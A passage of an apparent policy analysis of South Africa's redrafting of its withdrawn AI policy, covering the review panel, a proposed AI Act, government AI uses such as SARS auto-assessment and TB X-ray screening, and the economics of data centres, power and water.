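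The draft policy was formally withdrawn more than six weeks after the minister had disowned it. SAnews reported Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal on 5 June, and the notice followed in a Gazette dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Because the notice took effect on publication, the draft formally remained open for comment until the comment period ended on 10 June.

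### The panel and the rewrite

In May Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review the draft. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. The other members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, who directs the University of Pretoria's African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence;
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town;
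- Heather Irvine, co-head of the technology practice at Bowmans;
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission;
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of the information security centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body;
- Lufuno Tshikalange, a lawyer.

The group has the technical and legal knowledge that the first draft lacked, and Gillwald's institute had already studied the 2024 framework closely. The group includes nobody from a trade union.

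The department writes the policy with advice from the panel. Jeanette Morwane, an acting deputy director-general, told MPs that the experts would assess whether the draft's positions and evidence were sound and identify what to revise, expand or remove. They would also recommend real publications to replace the fictitious ones and answer questions from the minister. After the department has redrafted the text, the panel is to give a final opinion on whether it reflects its recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

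That last task is the most useful safeguard if the department publishes the opinion, but the mandate Morwane described does not require it to. The instruction to find replacement sources is more doubtful, because looking for publications to support a position officials have already written is a poor way to make policy, even if every publication exists. Much will depend on how freely the panel uses its power to recommend removals.

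Malatsi and his Cabinet colleagues have described the job differently from one another. He told MPs in May that a reasonable amount of the draft's substance had not been widely contested until the references came to light. But the public had only two weeks of a 60-day comment period to contest it. When Ntshavheni announced Cabinet's decision in June, she said the rework should ensure that the policy achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. This is a larger task than correcting the references, and it better justifies taking most of a year.

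The department's timetable has slipped since then. In May it planned to submit the new text to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, which TechCentral noted was nine months after the withdrawal. It still hoped to finish the policy by the end of March 2027. Sixty days of comment from mid-January would have ended in mid-March, leaving only about two weeks to read the submissions, revise the text and return to Cabinet.

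By late October the drafters were working towards a 30 November deadline, with the text due before Cabinet by March 2027 and public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The finished policy had originally been due in March, but now only a new draft was due by then. It is unclear whether the drafters met the November deadline, and the public could not easily tell, because an official had said the text would stay unpublished until Cabinet approved it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

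The first attempt's timetable gives a rough idea of when South Africa might adopt an AI policy. In 2026 the Gazette notice appeared nine days after Cabinet's final sitting on the draft, and comments were to close two months later. On that schedule, if Cabinet approves the new draft at the end of March 2027, comments would close in June. The department allowed almost ten months between the close of comments on the first draft and the final policy. At that pace, South Africa would adopt the policy in early 2028, more than a year after the president's action plan is due. The department might move faster this time, since it has expert reviewers and the first attempt was embarrassing.

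### MPs and the proposed AI Act

Parliament's communications committee sought an update on the rewrite in November. The officials redrafting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), published on 24 November. Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026) gives the same account.

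Officials often decline to discuss a text that their minister has not yet taken to Cabinet. This is reasonable, because ministers need room to disagree in private and a leaked draft can harden positions. But the department could have told the committee whether the work was on schedule, or what the panel had recommended removing, without sharing the draft. Because nobody had checked the first version, the department had more reason than usual to show how it was checking the second.

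At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which would place AI across the economy under one law. This would go well beyond the department's April draft, in which new legislation was an option for sectors where it seemed appropriate, starting with uses that affect people's safety and rights.

The argument for an Act is that several of the draft's proposals would not work without one. Only a law could give a new authority the power to enter a company, inspect its software and fine it. The same is true of letting an ombudsperson overturn an insurer's decision and imposing a levy to pay for an insurance fund. Companies could also plan more confidently around a clear law than around a policy that the next minister can rewrite.

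The drawback of legislation is the time it takes. Most of South Africa's data protection law, signed in November 2013, did not come into force until July 2020. A detailed AI law on a similar schedule would start to apply in the mid-2030s, to technology that did not exist when it was written. A shorter law that created a regulator and left the technical rules to regulations would be easier to keep up to date, but it would give officials wide powers with less scrutiny.

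The Constitution allows a committee of the National Assembly to introduce a bill, so MPs need not wait for Malatsi. But only the finance minister can introduce a bill that imposes a tax or levy, and no party has a majority. The committee's chair, the ANC's Khusela Sangoni-Diko, a former spokesperson for Ramaphosa, argued in July that countries should see governance as a strategic advantage in AI rather than a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Under her, the committee is likely to keep an Act under consideration, and that prospect gives MPs some leverage over a department that will not brief them.

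### A plan before its policy

The department had intended to follow the conventional order, with the policy first, then a strategy for each sector, and then implementation plans with timelines, milestones and responsible institutions. Ramaphosa has asked for the implementation plans by February 2027, when the policy will be at best a confidential draft.

The government has said little about how the two will fit together. Ramaphosa evidently wants both, but he did not say whether the policy would have to follow the plan, or which would prevail if they disagreed. The withdrawn draft shows where they might:

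| Subject | Withdrawn draft policy | Instructions for the action plan |
|---|---|---|
| First uses of AI | Education, healthcare and agriculture, with public administration as a tool | The same four areas |
| Coordination | A standalone AI commission, with the communications department as custodian of the policy | A team under the Presidency, and a plan that assigns responsibilities |
| Start-ups | An innovation fund, grants and tax breaks, with no amounts | A R100 million fund and a credit guarantee |
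| Computing | Foreign cloud services and local investment, side by side | New data centres at home, and exports of computing |
| Regulation | Duties graded by risk, and new oversight bodies | "Appropriate regulatory safeguards" |

The simplest arrangement would be for officials to choose projects for the plan that almost any version of the policy would support, and for the policy to supply the rules later. For example, few people would object to improving the appointment system for clinics before Cabinet has adopted a definition of AI. The first row of the table suggests that this approach is already being used, because Ramaphosa's areas for early action are the withdrawn draft's critical sectors, in the same order. Whoever wrote his list may well have consulted the draft.

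The plan could settle questions about coordination and computing before the policy is written. Cabinet has said the plan must make clear which institutions are responsible, and the draft policy had given the leading role to Malatsi's department. If the plan gives that role to the Presidency, the department will have to fit its policy to that decision. Similarly, an investor who has started building a data centre because of the president's plan will not stop because a later policy gives preference to foreign cloud services.

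The government could also treat the plan as provisional and revise it once the policy is ready. Ramaphosa can change the plan whenever he likes, but contracts, buildings and patient records on a supplier's servers are harder to change. This approach would therefore work only if the commitments made under the plan are small or easy to leave.

All three will probably happen at once, in different parts of the plan. Trouble is most likely over institutions, where the Presidency could decide the responsibilities of a coalition partner's minister for him.

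Impatience with the policy process is understandable, because a government that waited for a final policy might not start work until 2028, nearly four years after the framework. Departments can already buy software and train staff under their existing powers, and existing laws, including the data protection act, apply to AI with or without a policy. Officials would also learn things from early projects that a panel cannot learn from reading. The withdrawn draft recommended using public administration to test AI policies and frameworks before adopting them widely.

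There is also a good argument for settling the rules first. *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) argued on 1 December for including rules from the start rather than adding them later. Retrofitting is often expensive. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that cannot explain its results, and a later policy requires explanations, the hospital must replace the system, pay the supplier to alter it or ask for an exemption. Suppliers and officials who have built their work around the original system will want the exemption.

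The policy process also gives the public a formal chance to comment, which the plan so far does not. That chance matters more after April. Malisa-van der Walt (2026), in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy*, argued that the revised draft must win back public trust. This will be harder if people think the government made the important decisions in the plan and is consulting them only on the rest.

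The stronger case is for starting before the policy is final, with small projects and some temporary rules. The government does not need a national policy to regulate its own use of AI. The communications department told MPs in May that it was enforcing an internal framework on how its staff use AI, and the minister for the public service could issue directives to other departments. Those directives could reuse several requirements from the withdrawn draft: name an official responsible for each system, assess its effect on people's rights before using it, tell those people in plain language that it is in use, and give them a human being to complain to. Contracts signed in the meantime could be short and allow the government to cancel if the rules change.

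Decisions that would be hard to reverse could then wait for the policy, or at least for public comment on it. These include long commitments of public money or electricity to data centres and the creation of a permanent AI authority. The plan could identify which of its actions depend on the policy, and Malatsi's drafters could see that list before their text goes to Cabinet in March.

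## First priority: AI in public services

Ramaphosa wants the action plan to begin with uses of AI that the government can introduce quickly, but he and Cabinet have named only areas, not specific uses, and the list has changed twice. His newsletter of 16 November listed education, healthcare and criminal justice, according to SAnews' *SA to harness the AI revolution for inclusive growth and jobs* (2026). Four days later, Mzekandaba reports, he left out criminal justice and added agriculture, public administration and "service delivery", the usual South African term for water, electricity, refuse collection and similar services. Cabinet's version of 27 November added public infrastructure and left out agriculture.

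The South African Revenue Service (SARS), the national tax authority, has since backed the plan. Its commissioner, Johnstone Makhubu, said SARS could contribute practical lessons, according to SAnews' *SARS backs government drive to deploy AI for improved public services* (2026). SARS says it has used AI for more than ten years, and few South African institutions have used it on the same scale.

### Automatic tax assessment

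SARS works out the tax of millions of people without asking them to fill in a return. SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work* explains the process:

1. Employers, banks, medical schemes, retirement funds and other institutions send SARS their records of each taxpayer's income and contributions. SARS collects these between 1 April and 31 May, for the tax year that ended in February.
2. SARS enters the figures in the person's tax return and calculates the tax.
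3. If SARS is satisfied with the data and the calculation, it issues the assessment online and tells the taxpayer by SMS or email. In 2026 it did this between 1 and 12 July.
4. Taxpayers who agree do nothing. SARS pays refunds of R100 or more automatically, normally within 72 hours, and taxpayers who owe R100 or more must pay by the due date.
5. Taxpayers who disagree file a return themselves, which most had to do by 23 October in 2026. They cannot overwrite a figure that came from an employer or bank. They must ask that institution to send SARS a correction and then file.

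People with incomplete personal details or rental income do not normally get an automatic assessment. In 2026 SARS extended the system to some provisional taxpayers, who pay tax in instalments, usually because they have income besides a salary.

The system assessed 5 million people in 2024 and 5.8 million in 2025, according to iAfrica. ITWeb's *SARS’s expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026) reports that SARS had assessed more than 6.9 million returns this way by 30 September 2026. Between July and mid-October, SARS also paid R33 billion in refunds to 3.1 million taxpayers, an average of about R10,600 each. Of these refunds, 85% arrived within 72 hours.

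SARS includes automatic assessment in its list of AI systems, but none of the five steps needs machine learning. They are mostly record matching and arithmetic, although SARS may use AI to decide which assessments look safe to issue. Makhubu seems comfortable with this, and he advises the rest of government to "use the simplest method that works", keep people accountable and build in feedback from the start. For officials looking for quick projects, some of the best options might need very little AI.

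SARS reports that nearly 98% of taxpayers accepted their automatic assessments, but it counts silence as agreement (Davison, 2026, *SARS improves auto-assessments, but taxpayers warned to check carefully*). The 98% therefore includes people who checked every line, people who looked only at the refund and people who never opened the message. This makes acceptance a poor measure of accuracy, though iAfrica reported 99.6% acceptance in 2025 as a sign of "strong system accuracy".

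The two percentages may describe the same year. Dangazele's *Millions will get a tax SMS from SARS this July* attributes the 98% to the 2025 season. If so, SARS probably calculated the 99.6% soon after sending out the assessments, and more people then filed their own returns before the deadline.

If SARS has no record of someone's freelance income, its auto-assessment is too low, and the taxpayer may later face a penalty. If it has no record of a medical expense or retirement contribution, the person pays too much and may never notice. *Don't let SARS auto-assessment convenience cost you refunds, deductions or penalties* (Moodley, 2026) reports experts' warnings about missing information and wrong third-party data. SARS has also complained about the data and asked employers and other institutions to send more accurate figures on time, according to Moonstone's *SARS says poor employer data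 is disrupting auto-assessments*.

SARS could measure the error rate by having officials check a random sample of accepted assessments with the taxpayers. This would cost little compared with the whole system, and the error rate would be much more useful to other departments than the acceptance rate.

### Ask Lwazi

In 2021 SARS's digital assistant, Lwazi, was a chatbot that offered users a menu of services. In December 2024 SARS launched the first phase of an AI version that answered questions in ordinary language from guides and other published material (SARS 2024). An upgrade in October 2025 gave users access to their own tax information. According to SARS's *Ask Lwazi* (2025), they can now get their tax number, statement of account and notice of assessment, and check the status of an audit or refund.

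Two tax professionals tried the first version for Polity's *Tax Practitioners Vote Against SARS AI* (2024). They asked what to do after living abroad for two years without paying tax. The assistant gave a detailed answer about tax residency and recommended consulting a professional or SARS for personal advice. That was sensible, but one question is too few to judge the assistant by. The same article reports a poll of practitioners about a hypothetical AI tax official, rather than this assistant, at a webinar held just before the launch. A third said they would not deal with such an official, 42% said it depended and 17% were willing.

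Ask Lwazi now handles more than 3 million interactions a year, or roughly 8,000 a day. SARS says its officials used to handle these, which suggests a large saving in staff time. The size of that saving is hard to estimate, because an "interaction" could be a single question or a whole conversation, and some people probably ask the assistant questions they wouldn't have queued to ask an official. Neither SAnews nor Malinga (2026), in *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually*, reports how often the assistant is wrong, how many users still need an official's help afterwards, or what it costs. Without those figures, the Presidency's team cannot tell whether a similar assistant would be worth buying for, say, the social grants agency.

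Errors will matter more as the assistant takes on more tasks. SARS says it is moving towards "agentic" capability, meaning the software would act for users as well as answer their questions. Someone who gets the wrong filing deadline from Ask Lwazi today can still check it elsewhere, but if the software submits the wrong form, somebody has to correct it afterwards.

### Finding fraud and collecting debt

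SARS also uses models that taxpayers never see. Some sort its tax base of more than 36 million people, companies and other entities by how likely each is to comply, and flag unusual activity. Others estimate which debts SARS is most likely to recover, so that staff can pursue those first. SARS collects more than R110 billion a year in overdue tax, but that total does not show how much the models add.

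SARS told Scrolla.Africa (*Sars unleashes AI on tax cheats*) that AI does not trigger any compliance action by itself, and that staff check each warning of possible fraud against other information before starting an audit or investigation. Makhubu says higher-risk uses also need stronger testing, explanations and records that an auditor can follow.

SARS relies on taxpayers to find the mistakes in automatic assessments, because its officials could not have read 6.9 million of them in two weeks. This is reasonable for a salaried employee with one job and a smartphone, but it works less well for people who do not understand the form. SARS should probably check more of those people's assessments itself.

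### Health, home affairs and social grants

One of the better-documented uses of AI in health is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The Africa Health Research Institute tested a program called CAD4TB in a mobile screening project in rural KwaZulu-Natal and published the results in 2021. Staff X-rayed 9,914 people and took sputum samples from those who had symptoms or whose X-ray CAD4TB scored above a threshold. Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people. Almost four in five of them had no symptoms, so the project found them only because of their X-ray scores.

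The version of the software used in the field detected as many of the confirmed cases as a radiologist did but raised more false alarms. A newer version roughly matched the radiologist on both detection and false alarms. The researchers could not count every missed case because they did not test people who had neither symptoms nor a high score. This was a research project, but the tuberculosis programme has since used similar software in mobile X-ray units. The software suits Ramaphosa's request for quick applications because it does one narrow job, a laboratory checks the result, and radiologists are scarce in rural areas.

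Banks and government agencies send fingerprints or photographs to the Department of Home Affairs every day, and its software compares them with the national population register. The old version was so unreliable that more than half of the checks failed. After an upgrade in 2025, the department said that fewer than 1% failed and that answers came back within a second. These are the department's own figures, but unlike SARS's figures for Ask Lwazi, they compare performance before and after the change. The department also raised the price of an immediate check from 15 cents to R10, and some banks objected that this would make it expensive to serve poor customers.

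Also in late 2025, Home Affairs began using machine learning to process visas. It first limited the system to G20 delegates from China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, then opened it to tourists from the same countries. Starting with a small group was a sensible way to turn a pilot into a service.

Social grants show the risks of automating decisions in public services. The South African Social Security Agency pays R370 a month to roughly eight million people with little or no income. To decide who qualifies, it automatically checks applicants against other government databases and looks for money entering their bank accounts. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found parts of this system unlawful. People could apply only online, the databases could be out of date, and the agency could treat money from a relative as income. The government sought leave to appeal.

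The grant system and automatic tax assessment both use records from other institutions to make a decision about a person. But a salaried taxpayer usually has an employer who must report accurate figures, several months to object and enough money to live on in the meantime, while a grant applicant may have none of these. Work under the fourth priority will have to address the legal rules on automated decisions, but officials choosing projects under the first could start with services where a wrong answer does less harm.

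### What these systems need first

South Africa has a good basis for digital identity. Citizens have a national identity number, and Home Affairs holds their fingerprints and photographs. In the 2024/25 financial year, it issued a record 3.6 million or so smart identity cards. Millions of people still use the older green identity book, which is easier to forge. The country also lacks a single way for people to prove their identity online to all departments.

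The government's digital transformation roadmap, published in May 2025, is meant to provide one. It has four main projects: a digital identity, a system for departments to exchange data, digital payments, and a platform called MyMzansi, where people could find government services without paying for mobile data. A unit in the Presidency coordinates the work, which is part of the second phase of Operation Vulindlela. The roadmap overlaps heavily with the first priority of the AI action plan, and the simplest course would be to have the same people run both.

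SARS is meanwhile building its own digital identity system. ITWeb reports that the system will use biometrics and a second security check, and let taxpayers see all their SARS accounts in one place. SARS has good reason not to wait, because criminals who take over a taxpayer's account can steal the refund. But if the health department and the grants agency also build their own systems, people will have several digital identities, and the government will have to pay to connect them.

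Linked and accurate records are harder to create. SARS has them because section 26 of the Tax Administration Act, cited in its *Third Party Data*, requires banks, insurers and medical schemes to submit information about taxpayers. No equivalent flow of data exists for most patients or small farmers. The health department has a system that registers patients at public clinics, but many clinics and hospitals still keep medical notes on paper, so little of that information is available to software. Schools are in a better position because most public schools record marks and attendance in the same administrative program, though someone still has to enter the marks correctly.

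Internet access is uneven. In Statistics South Africa's household survey for 2023, about 79% of households had at least one member who could get online somewhere, but only about 15% had an internet connection at home. Most people therefore depend on mobile phones and pay for data as they use it. SARS has adapted by offering services through WhatsApp and through short codes that work on a basic phone. Government sites need connections too. The first phase of SA Connect, the national broadband programme, reached 970 of them, in a country with more than 22,000 public schools and 3,000 clinics. Some provinces have built their own networks, so more sites are connected than this figure suggests.

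Trained staff may be the hardest requirement to meet in 90 days. SARS is legally outside the ordinary public service and sets its own terms of employment, which helps it hire data scientists. Its previous commissioner, Edward Kieswetter, said in the annual report, as reported by ITWeb, that SARS could not work in a digital economy without investing in people as well as technology. A provincial hospital has less freedom over pay and often struggles to fill nursing posts.

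Buying technology has also been slow because departments had to get much of it through the State Information Technology Agency. In May 2025 Malatsi changed the regulations to let departments buy elsewhere if the agency was too slow or too expensive. That makes rapid implementation more realistic, provided departments have someone who can judge suppliers' offers.

### Oosthuizen's open letter

Marius Oosthuizen, a specialist in strategic foresight, thinks the government risks doing things in the wrong order. In an open letter of 4 December, he puts audits, wastewater and digital identity ahead of Silicon Valley ambitions because, he writes, "the devil is in the resource-limitation details".

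Asked about failing services at the end of the visit, however, Ramaphosa said the country needed new solutions and that technology could help provide them, according to SAnews' *AI can help tackle South Africa’s service delivery challenges* (2026). He mentioned water shortages, unemployment and the cost of living, and argued that better use of information would make the state more capable.

Oosthuizen is right about how bad the basics are. For the 2023/24 financial year, only 41 of 257 municipalities received clean audits, meaning the auditor-general found accurate accounts and no significant problems with performance reports or compliance with the law. A national inspection published in 2022 put 39% of municipal wastewater systems in a critical state. These systems need pumps, maintenance and qualified operators. AI might predict when a pump will fail, but that is little help if the municipality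 cannot afford a new one.

Audits are relevant to AI because a municipality that cannot account for its spending is likely to have poor records of other things too, such as who lives at an address or how much water they use. Software that used those records for billing would send out wrong bills faster. The grants judgment shows what can happen when an agency automates decisions with unreliable data.

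Ramaphosa can point to the KwaZulu-Natal X-ray project, which found tuberculosis in people who had no symptoms and did not need the local municipality to pass an audit first. He can also point to water services, where municipalities lose or fail to bill for nearly half of the water they supply. Software that finds leaks could help a town whose repair crews have time to fix them.

SARS's history partly supports both men. Under Tom Moyane, its commissioner from 2014, SARS lost experienced staff and stopped modernising its technology. A commission of inquiry led by Judge Robert Nugent found a massive failure of governance, and Ramaphosa dismissed Moyane in 2018. SARS introduced automatic assessment in 2020, the year after Kieswetter took over. It had to repair its management before the technology could work well, as Oosthuizen's argument suggests. But it did not wait for the rest of the state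 to recover, and the new system helped improve the service.

The sensible order therefore depends on the service. The government need not audit every municipality before a clinic can use software to read X-rays, but it should check the records each project will use before funding it. Digital identity should come early in any case, since Oosthuizen wants it and the government's roadmap already includes it.

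The two men's disagreement is mostly about resources. An AI project that uses private money and a few specialists takes little away from wastewater plants, but Oosthuizen's objection is strong if the project takes engineers or maintenance money from a municipality short of both. The plan could help settle this by stating which budget will pay for each project and whose staff will do the work.

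## Second priority: data centres and the export of computing

Ramaphosa wants South Africa to attract data centres with its sun, wind and reformed electricity market, and to sell part of their computing capacity to customers abroad. "We now have excess power," he said at Stanford, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Is More Than a Data Centre Host* (2026). He said other countries believe the United States is shunning data centres, and he invited companies to build them in South Africa instead. He also told investors that South Africa wants to work with them at every stage of the technology, not only provide the site.

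SAnews' *South Africa an AI infrastructure investment destination of choice* (2026) reports that in San Jose he suggested putting data centres on the sites of old power stations. He wanted government to coordinate approvals, land and electricity connections for investors. Available land may also be an advantage. Malinga's *Land availability gives SA edge in data centre race* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm DC Byte, which found that shortages of land and power in cities such as London, Frankfurt and Dublin are pushing developers towards newer markets.

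### How a country exports computing

A country exports computing when someone abroad pays to use machines inside it. Suppose a software company in Nairobi runs a customer service assistant on AI chips in Johannesburg. Each question travels by cable to Johannesburg, where the chips produce an answer that is sent back. The Nairobi company pays for the hours it uses the chips or for the amount of text they process. In a second note on African AI, Baker McKenzie (2026) observed that AI companies increasingly charge by use, which makes the cost of the underlying computing easier to see.

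Where the money goes depends on who owns the machines. If a South African company owns them, the Nairobi customer pays that company, and the whole payment counts as a South African export. If an American cloud company owns them, the customer may well have a contract with a subsidiary in another country, which pays the South African subsidiary for running the centre. In that case, only the internal payment reaches South Africa, and the company has considerable influence over its size. Some data-centre operators, including Teraco, South Africa's largest, rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. They earn rent wherever their tenants' users live.

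Some of the money stays in the country in every case. Builders earn wages for a few years, and then a much smaller permanent staff does. The municipality collects property rates, and the state taxes whatever profit the local company declares, normally at 27%. The centre also buys electricity for as long as it runs. Most of the money spent on chips leaves the country at once, because South Africa does not make them.

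### The 70% claim

Ramaphosa said at his closing briefing in California that South Africa had "more than 70% of Africa's total data centers", SAnews reported. This is wrong as a count of buildings. Intelpoint's *South Africa accounts for 22% of Africa’s 282 data centres* uses a February 2026 directory that lists 61 in South Africa. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa* (2026) gives a total of 211 for the continent in 2025, with nearly half in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt combined.

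Ramaphosa had been more precise in July, when he told a Google conference in Johannesburg that the country had "approximately 70 percent of Africa's hyperscale data centre capacity", according to The Presidency's text. That figure covers only the hyperscalers' very large centres, and the industry measures capacity in megawatts (MW) of power available to the computers. Five days later, he said only that the country had "a significant proportion" of Africa's large data centre capacity, in a newsletter that Polity's *South Africa is building a secure and inclusive digital future* (2026) reproduces. By November he had dropped both "hyperscale" and "capacity" from the claim.

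The figure probably comes from industry research of about 2021. ITWeb Africa's *SA alone accounts for majority of Africa's datacentre capacity* describes a study for Digital Council Africa, an industry body, that found South Africa had more than two-thirds of the continent's capacity. The study gave Africa's total in square metres of server space, so the original figure may not have been a share of power capacity in megawatts.

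Current estimates in megawatts do not settle the matter. Reuters' *South Africa's data centre 'gold rush' risks resource crunch* (2026) gives South Africa more than 50 data centres with a combined 350 MW. NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, gives 408 MW. DC Byte's *South Africa* gives 665 MW, including centres still being built or planned. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports an industry association's figure of 360 MW in operation across the whole of Africa. If both that and the Reuters figure were right, South Africa would have 97% of the continent's capacity, which is not credible, so the surveys evidently count different things. A 70% share of large-scale capacity is plausible, and Ramaphosa should return to that claim.

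The share also matters less than the size of the total. OpenAI and its partners planned about 1,200 MW for a single AI site in Abilene, Texas, more than three times South Africa's 350 MW. Teraco's Isando campus near Johannesburg, the country's largest, has 70 MW. Africa has 0.6% of the world's capacity, and the industry association does not expect that share to grow even if companies build everything they have announced.

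### Investments so far

| Company | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | R30.4 billion, announced in 2023 | Large centres operating in Cape Town; spending planned until about 2029 |
| Microsoft | R5.4 billion, announced in March 2025, on top of more than R20 billion already spent | Centres operating; expansion to include Nvidia AI chips |
| Google | No separate figure for its Johannesburg centres | Centres operating; a connectivity hub in the Eastern Cape announced in July 2026 |
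| Teraco | About US$877 million (R14.5 billion) for four new centres | Nearly 190 MW in all by February 2026; new centres planned for 2025 and 2026 |
| Vantage Data Centers | US$1 billion (R16.5 billion) | Campus north of Johannesburg under construction since 2021 |
| Equinix, Johannesburg | R7.5 billion | First centre expanding to 24 MW; land for further expansion undeveloped |
| Equinix, Cape Town | Not stated | Approved by the city in July 2026; estimated to need 160 MW |

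Most of these amounts come from TechCentral and from SAnews' *South Africa is building a secure and inclusive digital future* (2026). The Johannesburg entry for Equinix comes from Whitehead's *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW* (2026). All the projects predate the Silicon Valley visit. In February 2026 Ramaphosa said he expected more than R50 billion of investment in data centres over three years, and much of the table probably counts towards that.

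Announced capacity is a poor guide to what companies will use. Bryce Allan, Teraco's head of sustainability, told Reuters that some developers inflate their figures, which he called "bragawatts", and that a centre takes years to reach even half its stated capacity. Moyo (2026) reports in *SA's data centre boom brings fresh power demands* that computers in Africa's data centres drew on average less than half the power installed for them in 2025, according to Electron Intelligence, an energy data company. The company also found that only 52% of the capacity announced for the continent has a scheduled opening date before 2036.

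The government may offer incentives. In his February Budget speech, the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, said that data infrastructure should be considered as critical as electricity, ports and transport, and that the Treasury would explore ways to help it expand. TechCentral suggested that incentives could include special economic zones, where companies pay 15% tax on profits instead of 27%. The industry welcomed the speech but was still waiting for details (McLeod, 2026, *Data centre 'critical infrastructure' tag welcomed, but detail still thin*). A lower tax rate might attract more data centres, but South Africa would collect less tax from each one.

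Money for new data centres may be harder to find than it was when Ramaphosa planned his trip. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% in a day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction in the United States. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

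Most of the companies in the table are American, and they or their lenders could respond by postponing projects. A South African site without signed customers would be easy to postpone. But if American states make building harder, as New York did in July with a moratorium, companies will look abroad, which is what Ramaphosa is hoping for. The action plan should probably not be based on getting both rapid investment and generous terms from investors.

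### The electricity bill of a 100-megawatt centre

A data centre that draws 100 MW all year would be larger than any single campus in South Africa today but small by the standards of new AI sites abroad. Its electricity use and cost are easy to estimate:

1. **Use:** 100 MW × 8,760 hours in a year = 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh).
2. **Share of national supply:** South Africa produces roughly 230 TWh a year, so the centre would use about 0.4% of it.
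3. **Cost:** Electron Intelligence puts the price of grid electricity with on-site backup at US$126.78 per MWh for a South African data centre. The yearly bill would be about US$111 million, or R1.8 billion at July's exchange rate of about R16.50 to the dollar.
4. **Cost with some solar power:** If the centre also bought solar electricity from a distant plant, the price would fall to US$112.19 per MWh and the bill to about US$98 million, or R1.6 billion.

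A real centre would probably use a little less. The 12 MW centre in Electron Intelligence's model uses 97,000 MWh a year. At that rate, 100 MW of computers would use about 808,000 MWh a year, which would cost about R1.7 billion.

These are large sums for a utility or a municipality, but an AI company spends much more on chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in August 2025 that a 1,000 MW AI data centre costs US$50–60 billion, including about US$35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that rate, Nvidia's products for a 100 MW data centre would cost US$3.5 billion, or US$700 million a year if they last five years, which is more than six times the electricity bill.

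On Huang's figures, energy is not the main driver of a new AI centre's costs, although Baker McKenzie describes the cost of computing as driven largely by energy. The US$13 million a year that solar power would save is a modest attraction. An investor whose chips lose value every month will care more about a timely grid connection and uninterrupted power. South Africa's reforms will help most if they make its electricity supply dependable and grid connections quick.

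### Grid, water and cables

Eskom, the state-owned power utility, has electricity to sell. It imposed rolling blackouts almost every day in 2023, but reported a surplus during the winter peak of 2026, according to Magome and Gumede (2026), in *Civil rights groups call to halt South Africa’s data center boom*. The surplus comes partly from better-run power stations and partly from weak demand, since heavy industry now buys less electricity and many homes and businesses have installed solar panels. It may not last if the economy grows and Eskom closes its oldest coal stations.

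Data centres alone are unlikely to use it up. Electron Intelligence expects them to add 7.77 TWh to South Africa's yearly demand by 2035, about 3% of current production. If growth is slow, the increase would be about 3 TWh. The company therefore warns investors not to build power plants or substations for data centres that have not signed up customers.

Getting the electricity to a particular site is harder. The best places for wind and solar power are in the three Cape provinces, where the transmission lines have little or no spare capacity for new plants, while most data centres are in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria. At Stanford, Ramaphosa mentioned 14,000 kilometres of new lines, but Eskom's plan spreads them over about ten years. Local networks have limits too. Five Teraco centres in Johannesburg have a combined computing load of more than 130 MW, which the news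 site Daily Maverick compared with the demand of a small city such as Kimberley. These limits are a good argument for using old power station sites, which already have strong grid connections.

Many operators buy renewable power by "wheeling". A solar plant feeds electricity into the grid, and a data centre elsewhere takes out the same amount and pays to use the lines. Teraco is building a 120 MW solar farm in the sunny Free State province and expects to get all its energy from renewable sources by 2035. A farm of that size produces roughly a third of what a 100 MW data centre uses in a year. It produces nothing at night, so an operator's computers will then run mainly on coal unless it also buys wind power or batteries.

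Data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. Storing large amounts of diesel requires an environmental permit, and some operators discover only after expanding that they needed one, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*. They can then apply for approval and pay a fine of up to R5 million, about what a 100 MW centre would spend on electricity in a day.

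Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling needs a constant supply of fresh water, while closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water. Allan told Reuters that a 30 MW centre with a closed loop uses as much water in a year as an average restaurant. That is a company's description of its own technology, and it excludes the water used to generate electricity. Eskom's power stations use about 1.4 litres for each kilowatt-hour they produce, so a 100 MW centre running entirely on Eskom power would indirectly use more than a billion litres a year, mostly in the coal region of Mpumalanga. Buying wind or solar power would avoid most of this indirect use.

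Computing exports travel through undersea cables, and South Africa has good ones. Google's Equiano runs down the west coast of Africa from Portugal, and 2Africa, which Meta leads, goes around the continent. Data takes less than a fifth of a second to travel from London to Johannesburg and back. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot but is too long for some financial trading. Cable breaks are a greater concern. In March 2024, damage to four cables off West Africa slowed or cut internet services in several countries, including South Africa. An exporter would therefore have to pay for capacity on at least two separate routes.

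### Empowerment rules

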